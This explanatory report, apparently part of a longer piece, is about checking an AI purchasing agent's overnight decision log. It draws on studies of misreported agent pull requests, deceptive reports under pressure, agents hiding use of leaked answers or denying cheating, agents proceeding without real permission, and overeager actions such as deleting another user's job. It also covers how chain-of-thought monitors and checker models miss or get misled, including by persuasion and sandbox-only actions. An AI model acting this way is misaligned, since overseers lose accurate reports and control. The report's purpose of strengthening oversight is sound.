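For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from coding. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents with the changes those agents had made. A program gave each pull request a score:

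s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions were changed, and the last part checks whether the wording suits the type of task. Gong and colleagues treated a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 of these, or 1.7%.

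This method is practical for thousands of pull requests, but it doesn't check whether the code works as described. The score could be high even if an agent edited the right kind of file but didn't fix the rounding error it claimed to have fixed.

To test the method, two of the researchers read and labeled 600 pull requests. About 74% of those the program flagged were real mismatches, and the program found only 55% of the mismatches in the sample. Applying both figures to the 406 flagged pull requests gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550 serious mismatches, which is 2.4% of all the pull requests. Even this may be too low, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, so the sample probably contains too few of the high-scoring pull requests, where the missed cases would be. They also counted partial mismatches as matches.

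The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 cases. Some of Copilot's mismatched descriptions may be of planned work that it never did. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and for leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests they saw a number of these. Such descriptions are wrong but fairly easy to spot, and people accepted only 3.4% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests.

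Across all five agents, people accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of that gap. Based on the study's figures, people accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests from the other four agents and 82% of the rest. Some of those mismatched pull requests were false alarms, and others may have contained good code with a poor description.

A rate of about 2% is compatible with the 60% or so in the impossible tasks if most work succeeds. Suppose 12 of the purchasing agent's 400 entries concern something that failed, such as an order that a supplier rejected, and the agent reports seven of the 12 as successes. Then only 1.75% of the log is false, but it misreports more than half of the failures. The log's overall accuracy mostly reflects how often things go well, so a company that wants to judge its agent's honesty should find the failures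 in the trace and count how many of them the log reports as failures.

### False statements and omissions

A reviewer can compare the seven false entries with the trace, but would have had no entries to compare if the agent had left the failed orders out of the log. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate measures for false claims that a task is complete or verified, omission of facts that the user would clearly find important, and failure to disclose the model's own bad or lazy behavior. Sonnet 5 did broadly better on these measures than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

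In coding, false claims may be more common than omissions. Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 pull requests whose descriptions fully or partly mismatched the changes. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished. But many of the 432 came from the scoring program, which gives the most weight to whether the description mentions files that didn't change. That signal can detect false claims but not omissions, so omissions may be more common than these shares suggest.

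Software can find some omissions by working from the trace back to the log. It can list every tool call that placed, changed or cancelled an order and check whether a log entry links to it. If the purchasing agent made 403 such calls and only 400 have linked entries, the reviewer should look at the other three first. This check won't find facts missing from the log, such as Supplier A's lower price.

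Anthropic's June card includes a test of omissions called code summary honesty. The testers gave a model the transcript of a coding session in which something had clearly gone wrong, such as failed tests, a missing feature that had been requested, or design decisions the agent made without approval. They then asked for a status report or a pull request description, sometimes complimenting the work. The model failed if it didn't bring up the problems on its own.

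According to the card's text, earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but much better than every other Claude model tested. The exact rates are in a chart. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, gives figures that fit this description: 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5), and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

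This is a large improvement, and the test was hard in one respect, because Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user. It was easier than real work in two other respects, because the model summarized a session it hadn't carried out, and the transcripts were shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen similar failures in practice. Anthropic expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use, but that doesn't imply that the 4.6% will.

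The trend is hard to follow in later cards. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, nor the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the code summary test in its contents. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false if the harm seems low.

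Direct questions often reveal what a summary omits. In another test in the June card, models came across leaked answers while working on a problem. Mythos 5 failed to report the leaks in around 25% of the episodes, even when instructed to do so. When testers asked afterwards, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. But calling the use of leaked information "cheating" in the instructions made every Claude model less likely to mention it in its final explanation. For a decision log, this suggests ending each run with a few neutral questions, such as "Which steps failed?" and "What did you do that nobody asked for?" Reviewers would still need to check the answers against the trace.

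### Telling deception from error

A false entry can be a mistake or an attempt to mislead. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed behavior in which an agent misrepresents the situation through false or misleading statements or actions. Its test gives the agent access to the relevant facts, so missing information can't explain a false report. The agent might still overlook a fact in a long task, so the test doesn't entirely rule out error.

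The test has 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair have the same facts and tools, but one adds a reason or an opportunity to deceive: pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting demands. In one example of weak checking, the system only verifies that all attachments are present and otherwise accepts the agent's account of its review. Xu and colleagues tested nine recent models.

| Type of task | Neutral version: average (range) | Version with an inducement: average (range) |
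|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% (2.2–23.8%) | 51.3% (27.1–80.6%) |
| Writing and testing code | 9.7% (1.6–22.2%) | 37.3% (10.7–68.1%) |
| Long tasks in which the facts change | 31.3% (1.5–58.3%) | 87.0% (47.8–99.6%) |

Claude Fable 5 judged the answers and agreed with the combined verdict of human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. The situations are fictional and the inducements deliberate, so the right-hand column isn't a forecast for a normal night. Adding more inducements doesn't always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues combined all four for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3%, mainly because the model refused more often. They suggest it recognized the obvious manipulation. An ordinary bonus for closing orders quickly may therefore be a greater risk than an openly dishonest instruction.

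The long tasks are the closest to an overnight log. In these, new facts arrive and the agent has to reconsider what it recorded earlier. If the purchasing agent logs at eight that a delivery will arrive on Thursday, and at two the supplier postpones it to Monday, the entry is now false. An honest agent would add a correction. In the neutral version of these tasks, Xu and colleagues found deception in 53% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 58% for Opus 5. The tasks and models differ from those in the code summary test, so this doesn't contradict the 4.6% for Fable 5. But a good score on summaries of short sessions is weak evidence that a log covering a whole night will be honest.

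Intent is hard to establish even from inside the model. For the June card, Anthropic (2026) also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one case, a coding agent found the finished solution in the project's history and used it, but didn't mention this in its report to the user. The tool's output suggested that the model was presenting the choice as good engineering to satisfy a grader. In another case, Mythos 5 described an image that it had never received, and the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to fabrication. Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions and doesn't treat it as a reliable account of the model's thoughts.

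A reviewer who has only the log and the trace can usually at least tell whether the agent had the correct information when it wrote the entry. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that searched for a drug dose, printed "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific number. That agent had the correct information but ignored it, for whatever reason. The same check works for the filters if the software records the times. If the supplier's confirmation of one-inch filters arrived at 8:03 and the agent wrote "two-inch filters confirmed" at 8:05, better feedback alone may not prevent a repeat, and the software should compare the sizes itself. If the agent wrote the entry at 8:02, it hadn't yet received the confirmation, and the simplest fix is to make it wait for the supplier's reply before logging an order as confirmed.

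## Judging whether the stated reason drove the decision

A log entry can describe an order correctly and still give a reason that played no part in it. Suppose the purchasing agent writes this about the air filters:

> Chose Supplier B because it can deliver by Thursday.

The order did go to Supplier B, and B did promise delivery by Thursday. But the agent may have picked B only because B's quote came first in the list, in which case it would have chosen B even if B had needed another month.

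Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale names what drove the decision. It is separate from accuracy, which is how correctly the rationale describes what happened, and from plausibility, which is how convincing readers find it.

| Property | Question about this entry | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Did the order go to B, and did B promise Thursday? | Compare the entry with the trace |
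| Plausibility | Is delivery by Thursday a good reason to choose B? | Read the entry and the instruction |
| Faithfulness | Would the agent have chosen B without the Thursday date? | Run the decision again with a different date |

A reviewer who reads only the log is judging whether the stated reasons are plausible. Training that rewards persuasive summaries can make those reasons more plausible without making them more accurate about what drove the decision.

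Even if the order was a good one, an unfaithful rationale can do harm later, when somebody acts on it. A reviewer who thinks the agent gives too much weight to speed might tell it that Friday is early enough, and the agent would keep choosing whichever quote came first.

### How people explain their own choices

People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the psychological evidence and added several small experiments. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. According to *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, which revisits the effect, 12% chose the leftmost pair, 17% and 31% the next two, and 40% the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, virtually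 everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked why they made a choice often judge what would plausibly have caused it, without consulting any memory of how they decided. This would also explain why people are sometimes right about their reasons, since the real cause of a choice is often obvious.

The same habit leads people to name causes that had no effect. In one experiment, students read a passage from a novel with or without a description of a messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the emotional impact they reported, but 86% of those who read it thought it had increased the impact. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent and said this had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their opinion of him had lowered their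 rating of the accent. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has settled on Supplier B might rate B's reviews more highly because it already favors B, and then cite the reviews as its reason.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and *Right-side Bias* cites a later replication with mixed results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the usual interpretations are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report on. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed finer without knowing that its position made it seem so.

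Johansson, Hall and colleagues later provided more direct evidence in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). They asked people to choose between two options, then secretly gave them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices. If the same is true of agents, reviewers won't be able to tell faithful rationales from unfaithful ones, however carefully they read them.

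### Reasoning before a decision and reasons given afterwards

Many current AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can influence the decision, because the model produces each new word partly from the words it has already written. An agent usually writes the rationale for the log after the decision, and in that case the rationale can't have influenced the decision. It may still be faithful if the agent draws on its earlier reasoning.

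Nisbett and Wilson studied explanations that people gave afterwards, as an agent does in a decision log. Nearly all the research on AI models covers the reasoning they write beforehand, so it applies to log rationales only indirectly. But there is little reason to expect the rationales to be better. An influence that the reasoning left out will probably be missing from the rationale too, and the agent has had another chance to settle on a reason that sounds good.

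Researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

A reviewer may not be able to read a model's reasoning rather than its stated rationale. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared what AI providers showed their customers in May 2026, found that OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic offered several display settings, and the default for some of its newest models omitted the reasoning. Anthropic uses a model to write its summaries, which leave out more of a text that may already be incomplete.

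### The paired test

The usual way to test faithfulness is to run the same case twice, once with a cue and once without. A cue is a detail that could influence the decision but that the model may not mention. For the purchasing agent, it could be the order of the suppliers. The company would run the test on saved quotes, using a copy of the agent that can't place real orders.

1. Take 100 past purchases with two quotes each. List Supplier A first and record which supplier the agent chooses.
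2. Run all 100 again with Supplier B first and everything else unchanged.
3. Find the pairs in which the agent switched from A to B. Suppose there are 40.
4. Read the agent's rationales for choosing B in those 40 pairs and count how many mention the order of the list. Suppose 12 do.

The agent mentioned the cue in 12 of 40 cases (30%). In the other 28, it gave another reason, such as price or delivery, even though it had chosen A a moment earlier based on the same price and delivery date. With only 40 switches, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 18% to 45%.

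The 30% is also too low if some of the switches happened by chance, since agents don't always make the same choice twice, even with identical information. Suppose that in 10 other pairs the agent switched from B to A after B moved to the top of the list. Being listed first is unlikely to have counted against B, so those 10 switches were probably chance, and a similar number of the 40 may have been too. That would leave about 30 switches caused by the order, and the rate would be 12 out of 30, or 40%.

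Nisbett and Wilson made much the same correction in 1977. Students who had memorized the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight word pairs, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The researchers estimated how many students each pair had influenced by subtracting the number who gave the expected answer without seeing the pair from the number who gave it after memorizing the pair. They then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate. The results ranged from 0% to 244%, so for some words more people claimed to have been influenced than probably were.

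Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a general version of this correction:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is how often the model gives a certain answer with the cue, and p₀ is how often it gives that answer without it. R is the minimum share of the answers counted in p₁ that the cue must have influenced. If the purchasing agent chose B in 30 of the 100 purchases when B came second and in 60 when B came first, R is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. If 12 of the 60 rationales for choosing B (20%) mention the order, dividing 20% by 50% again gives 40%. The true rate may be lower because R is a minimum.

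If someone tries many cues and keeps the ones with the largest effects, some of those effects will be large partly by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a correction for this along with OpenAI's tests. Bürger and colleagues dealt with it by using one batch of up to 1,000 runs to choose cases and a second batch to measure the effect. A company could do the same on a smaller scale.

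The paired test measures an agent's rationales as a group. A reviewer can't use it to determine whether the order of the list decided a particular purchase, because the agent would sometimes have chosen B anyway. For this reason, Bürger and colleagues make no claims about single answers.

Researchers also disagree about whether omitting a cue makes a rationale unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it need not, because a model's internal computation may not translate cleanly into written steps. This objection is fair when the cue only tipped a close decision. A rationale about price and delivery is incomplete but hardly misleading if the two quotes were $5,000 and $4,995, but the omission is serious if the agent took a $5,000 quote over a $4,000 one because it came first. It would therefore help to report the price difference in each switched pair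 as well as the number of switches.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test on language models. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the prompt began with several solved examples in which the correct answer was always (A). Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but only one of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers reviewed mentioned the bias.

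Those models were not trained to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two that were. The researchers added a hint to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the models changed their answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't evidence that an explanation is complete.

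Results like these depend heavily on the model and the cue. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% for the professor hint, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which was not trained to reason at length, scored 43.9%. The models kept their correct answers in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading cue, and many didn't mention the cue in these cases either. The study counts this omission as hidden unfaithfulness, which seems too harsh because a model that ignored a cue has little reason to mention it.

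Simple hints have since become a less useful test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, so there are fewer changed answers to count. A company testing its own agent should probably choose cues from its own work, such as the order of quotes or a familiar brand name, and first check that they change some decisions.

These results show that a model can write a long, sensible explanation and leave out the thing that changed its answer. They all come from models at least a year and a half old, so the 25% and 39% are not estimates for a current agent.

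### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replied that many people had drawn too strong a conclusion from these studies. METR agreed that nobody should take written reasoning at face value, but argued that developers can still use it to catch dangerous behavior if it contains enough information to reveal that behavior, even when it leaves out some influences on the answer.

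METR suggested treating a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a story about its thinking. A person can recognize a friend's face without making notes, but most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and their notes show how they did it. Similarly, a model can follow a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down. Its failure to mention the hint is weak evidence about how well its written reasoning reflects what it did on tasks where it has to write.

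To test this, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Some of the clues took real work to use. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) showed that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect this.

Bürger and colleagues found an important exception when they gave the model Qwen3-8B the records of thyroid patients and asked it to choose among 10 conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning. Then they removed one sentence at a time from the record, such as the one stating the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the right diagnosis.

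The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases. An entry recording whether there was a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as a factor in its written reasoning. It sometimes repeated the patient's details at the start, but the researchers counted a detail only if the model used it in an argument.

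Details such as the patient's sex influenced the model's answer mostly through the written reasoning, which shifted toward a different diagnosis without naming the cause. To test whether the effect instead entered at the end, Bürger and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and added the missing detail only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

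METR's result and this one are compatible. Using a complicated clue takes many steps devoted to it, which are hard to leave out of the text. But a patient's sex can slightly bias many steps that are about other things. Bürger and colleagues suspect that written reasoning becomes reliable once a factor needs a long enough series of its own steps, but they haven't tested this. They also studied only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

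A purchasing log is more likely to reveal a calculation behind a decision than a preference. If the agent compares the total cost of a year-long contract under 12 price schedules, it probably has to write down the arithmetic, and a reviewer can follow it. But a slight preference for well-known brands could affect how the agent describes the quality, risk and service of every bid without appearing as a reason.

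### What newer models can do without writing

METR's argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and the range of such tasks shrank quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

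*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes across a wider set of tasks. The estimate can't be more precise because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

These times are for people solving math problems, and purchasing decisions may differ. Still, a person needs a few minutes at most to choose between two quotes for air filters. A model like GPT-6 Astra can very likely make that choice without writing anything down, so any reasoning it writes may have little to do with the choice. Most of the 400 entries in the purchasing agent's log concern decisions of this size or smaller.

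AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, found that existing oversight methods largely worked well but depended on features of current models that might not last, including reasoning in readable text.

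OpenAI's position has changed similarly. In December 2025, its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* described most leading reasoning models as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Reading their reasoning worked substantially better than reading only their actions and final answers in almost every setting. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was reporting a decline in monitorability. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company describing that model's reasoning as shorter and often lacking the evidence a monitor needs.

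OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models could do more without written reasoning if the underlying model was better at predicting text, and that some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows, which could help it evade monitors. Wang and colleagues call measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. Better prediction is one of developers' main aims in training, so the problem is unlikely to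 go away by itself.

Developers may be able to counteract a decline in how informative a model's reasoning is. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. It helped all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative. This wouldn't make a rationale strictly faithful, because a text that predicts an answer well can still leave out part of what caused it, but it would help people who have to rely on the text.

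### What a reviewer can conclude, and what to check

A plausible rationale is weak evidence of why an agent did something, so a reviewer should first ask whether the decision was right on the facts. The reviewer can answer that without knowing the agent's real reason. If Supplier B can deliver by Friday, sells the right filters and charges a fair price, the order can stand.

A rationale is still useful here because the reviewer can check its claims against the trace. For example, the agent never asked Supplier A for a delivery date, so faster delivery can't be why it chose B. Timestamps can also rule out a reason. If the agent placed the order at 8:02 and B's promise of Thursday arrived at 8:04, the promise didn't drive the choice. A reason can pass these checks and still not be the real one.

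A rationale that admits to a bad reason deserves more attention than one that gives a good reason. If the agent writes that it chose B because B was first in the list, the reviewer should look for the same pattern in other purchases. Even an admission can be wrong, as it was when students credited the messy crib. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score on their test by naming every detail as an influence. An agent told to list everything that might have affected its choice could therefore produce long rationales that are no more useful.

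Follow-up questions can help reviewers check stated reasons as well as find omissions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that models became easier to monitor when the monitor could also read their reasoning in response to follow-up questions. But the answers aren't dependable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated in AISI's tests on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

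For a large or frequently repeated decision, it is better to change the fact the agent cited as its reason and run the decision again. Suppose the agent cites B's delivery date and chooses B in 18 of 20 test runs with the original quotes. If it still chooses B in 17 of 20 runs when the delivery date is moved from Thursday to the following Tuesday, after the deadline, the date evidently matters very little. If it chooses B in only seven of 20 runs when B is listed second, the order of the list is a much better explanation. These tests show how the agent tends to decide, which the company needs to know before it changes the instructions. The company would have to repeat them after switching to a new model.

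Nobody can do this for 400 entries in an hour, but software can collect similar evidence every night with almost no extra work. It can shuffle the quotes before the agent sees them and record the order. When there are two quotes and their order doesn't matter, the agent should choose the first about half the time. If it chooses the first in 30 of 40 purchases, a result at least that high would happen by luck only about once in 900 times, and the reviewer has found an influence that the 40 rationales may never mention. Shuffling also stops the bias from favoring the same supplier every night. For simple purchases, the company could have the software pick the cheapest quote that meets the deadline. The reviewer then knows the reason for each choice and only has to check the prices and dates.

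## Sorting decisions by consequence, and how important ones get filed as routine

Reviewers can check an entry's facts or reasons only if they open it, and whether they open it depends mostly on its label. Suppose the purchasing agent's reviewer reads all 20 flagged entries and a random 20 of the 380 routine ones. The reviewer then has only about a 5% chance of seeing any particular routine entry, and on about nine nights out of ten will miss both of the consequential decisions filed as routine.

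| | Flagged | Filed as routine | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential | 6 | 2 | Recall: 6 of 8, or 75% |
| Harmless | 14 | 378 | |
| Measure | Precision: 6 of 20, or 30% | | |

Recall is the share of consequential decisions that the agent flagged, and precision is the share of flags that turned out to be consequential. After an hour's work the reviewer knows the precision is 30%, because 14 of the 20 flagged decisions were inconsequential. The reviewer can't work out the recall without also searching the decisions the agent filed as routine.

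This makes it easy to harm the sorting while appearing to improve it. Suppose the company, tired of false alarms, tells the agent to flag only what is clearly important. The agent now flags 10 entries, five of them consequential. Precision has risen from 30% to 50% and the reviewer has saved 15 minutes, but recall has fallen to 63% and nothing in the log shows it. Recall usually matters more, since a false flag takes 90 seconds to review and a missed contract can cost thousands of dollars.

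### Who assigns the label

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to label its own decisions as important or routine. It has already read the quotes and the instructions, so labeling takes little extra work. But a misunderstanding that leads to a bad decision can also lead to a wrong label. If the agent wrongly treats a cheaper part as equivalent to a certified one, it will buy the part and file the purchase as routine.

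Current products already rely on models to judge which decisions are consequential. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, Astra can ask the user a question in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions.

There seem to be no published figures on how well agents label their own logs. The closest figures come from OpenAI's tests of whether agents ask for confirmation before risky actions, reported in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

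| Type of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% |
| High-stakes communications | 99.9% | 98% |
| Confirmation in general | 91% | 94% |

The 2025 card defines its figures as how often the agent correctly confirms with the user before a relevant action, and describes the 91% as an underestimate caused by limitations of the test. The 2026 card doesn't define its scores, so the columns may not measure quite the same thing. In both cards, the agent almost never misses a payment, and most misses are in the broader category. Similarly, the purchasing agent probably wouldn't overlook a $50,000 transfer, but it could overlook a $40 part that somebody's safety depends on.

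An agent that recognizes 94% of consequential decisions still misses many over a long log. If it faces eight such decisions a night and has an independent 94% chance of recognizing each one, it recognizes all eight on only 61% of nights.

Asking for permission also helps only if the agent waits for a real answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when AISI tested the model in simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%).

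Written rules help agents that have poor judgment. The same card reports tests in simulated workplaces, where the instructions were ambiguous in order to cause mistakes. A policy on when to ask reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions in the relevant tests from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These are rates of bad outcomes in deliberately difficult tests, so they don't show how often either model failed to ask.

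Unlike a written policy, a fixed rule doesn't depend on the agent if it concerns effects that software can observe, such as the amount, the recipient and whether the action can be reversed. The company might flag every order that is over $2,000, comes from a new supplier or can't be canceled by noon. The agent's explanation can't change how such a rule labels an order, and the reviewer can look up exactly why an entry has its label. But the $40 safety part comes from a regular supplier who accepts cancellations, so all three rules miss it.

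Rules about the form of an action are much weaker than rules about its effects. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python". Since a Python script can contain any code, that rule permits nearly everything.

A second AI model can also assign the label. It can detect details that no rule covers, such as the missing certification number in an order for a fire-door hinge, but it makes mistakes too.

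| Source of the label | Main advantage | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Knows the task and adds almost no cost | Decisions that the agent itself misunderstood |
| Fixed rules on effects | Predictable, and the agent can't argue with them | Cheap or reversible-looking decisions with serious effects |
| A second model | Can recognize risks that nobody listed | Anything outside the material it receives |

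It seems best to use all three and flag an entry if any one of them would flag it. The agent should be able to raise a label that the rules assigned but not lower it.

### What the checking models see

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are the best-documented uses of a second model. Both decide whether an action can go ahead without a person's approval, so they do in real time much of what a labeling model would do for a log.

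Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Tools that can only read or search run automatically. Edits to files inside the user's project also run automatically, because the user can review them later through version control. A model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

That model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, since an agent might persuade the checker with a line such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes the results of the tool calls, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the checker did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

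The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more bad actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, although people who approve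 hundreds of prompts don't always review them carefully.

The checker is also designed not to receive tool results or edits inside the project. Without tool results, it can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. If the purchasing agent used the same design, the checker would receive the order for two-inch filters but not the supplier's confirmation of one-inch filters.

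Auto-review covers a narrower set of actions. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. When it requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. Trębacz and colleagues say this reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, but they don't specify exactly which parts of Codex's transcript it receives.

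Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. It approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In a separate test on artificial cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers were able to mislead it, and that a model hiding its intentions could avoid review by acting entirely within the sandbox.

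A company shouldn't treat approval by either system as evidence that a decision is routine. Both mainly check whether the agent had permission, and Auto-review will approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. If the company told its agent to sign a year-long contract, the checker should let it sign, but the contract should still be at the top of the reviewer's list. A model that sorts a log needs a different criterion, such as how much harm would result if the decision were wrong.

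The checker also needs to make different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent misses 25% of consequential decisions and a second model misses 17%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss about 4%. If the second model misses only decisions that the agent also misses, both miss 17%. OpenAI's figures for Auto-review suggest that this overlap can be a problem. On an internal test of computer-use safety, bad outcomes fell with Auto-review from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. If the setups were otherwise the same, Auto-review cut bad outcomes by 80% for the less careful agent and 25% for the more careful one. A plausible explanation is that the mistakes a careful agent still makes often look fine to the checker too.

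### Missing context

Important decisions most often get filed as routine because the agent lacks the information that shows why they matter. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent treated this as a small cleanup step, but the job could have belonged to someone else.

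The purchasing agent could make the same kind of mistake with a hinge. The catalog lists it as a $40 part, and only the building's safety file, which the agent has never opened, records that it holds a fire door. The company could mark certified parts in the catalog and have the software flag any substitution. Asking the agent to be more honest or cautious wouldn't fix the problem, and a second model with the same catalog would probably also classify the hinge as routine.

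### One large choice in small steps

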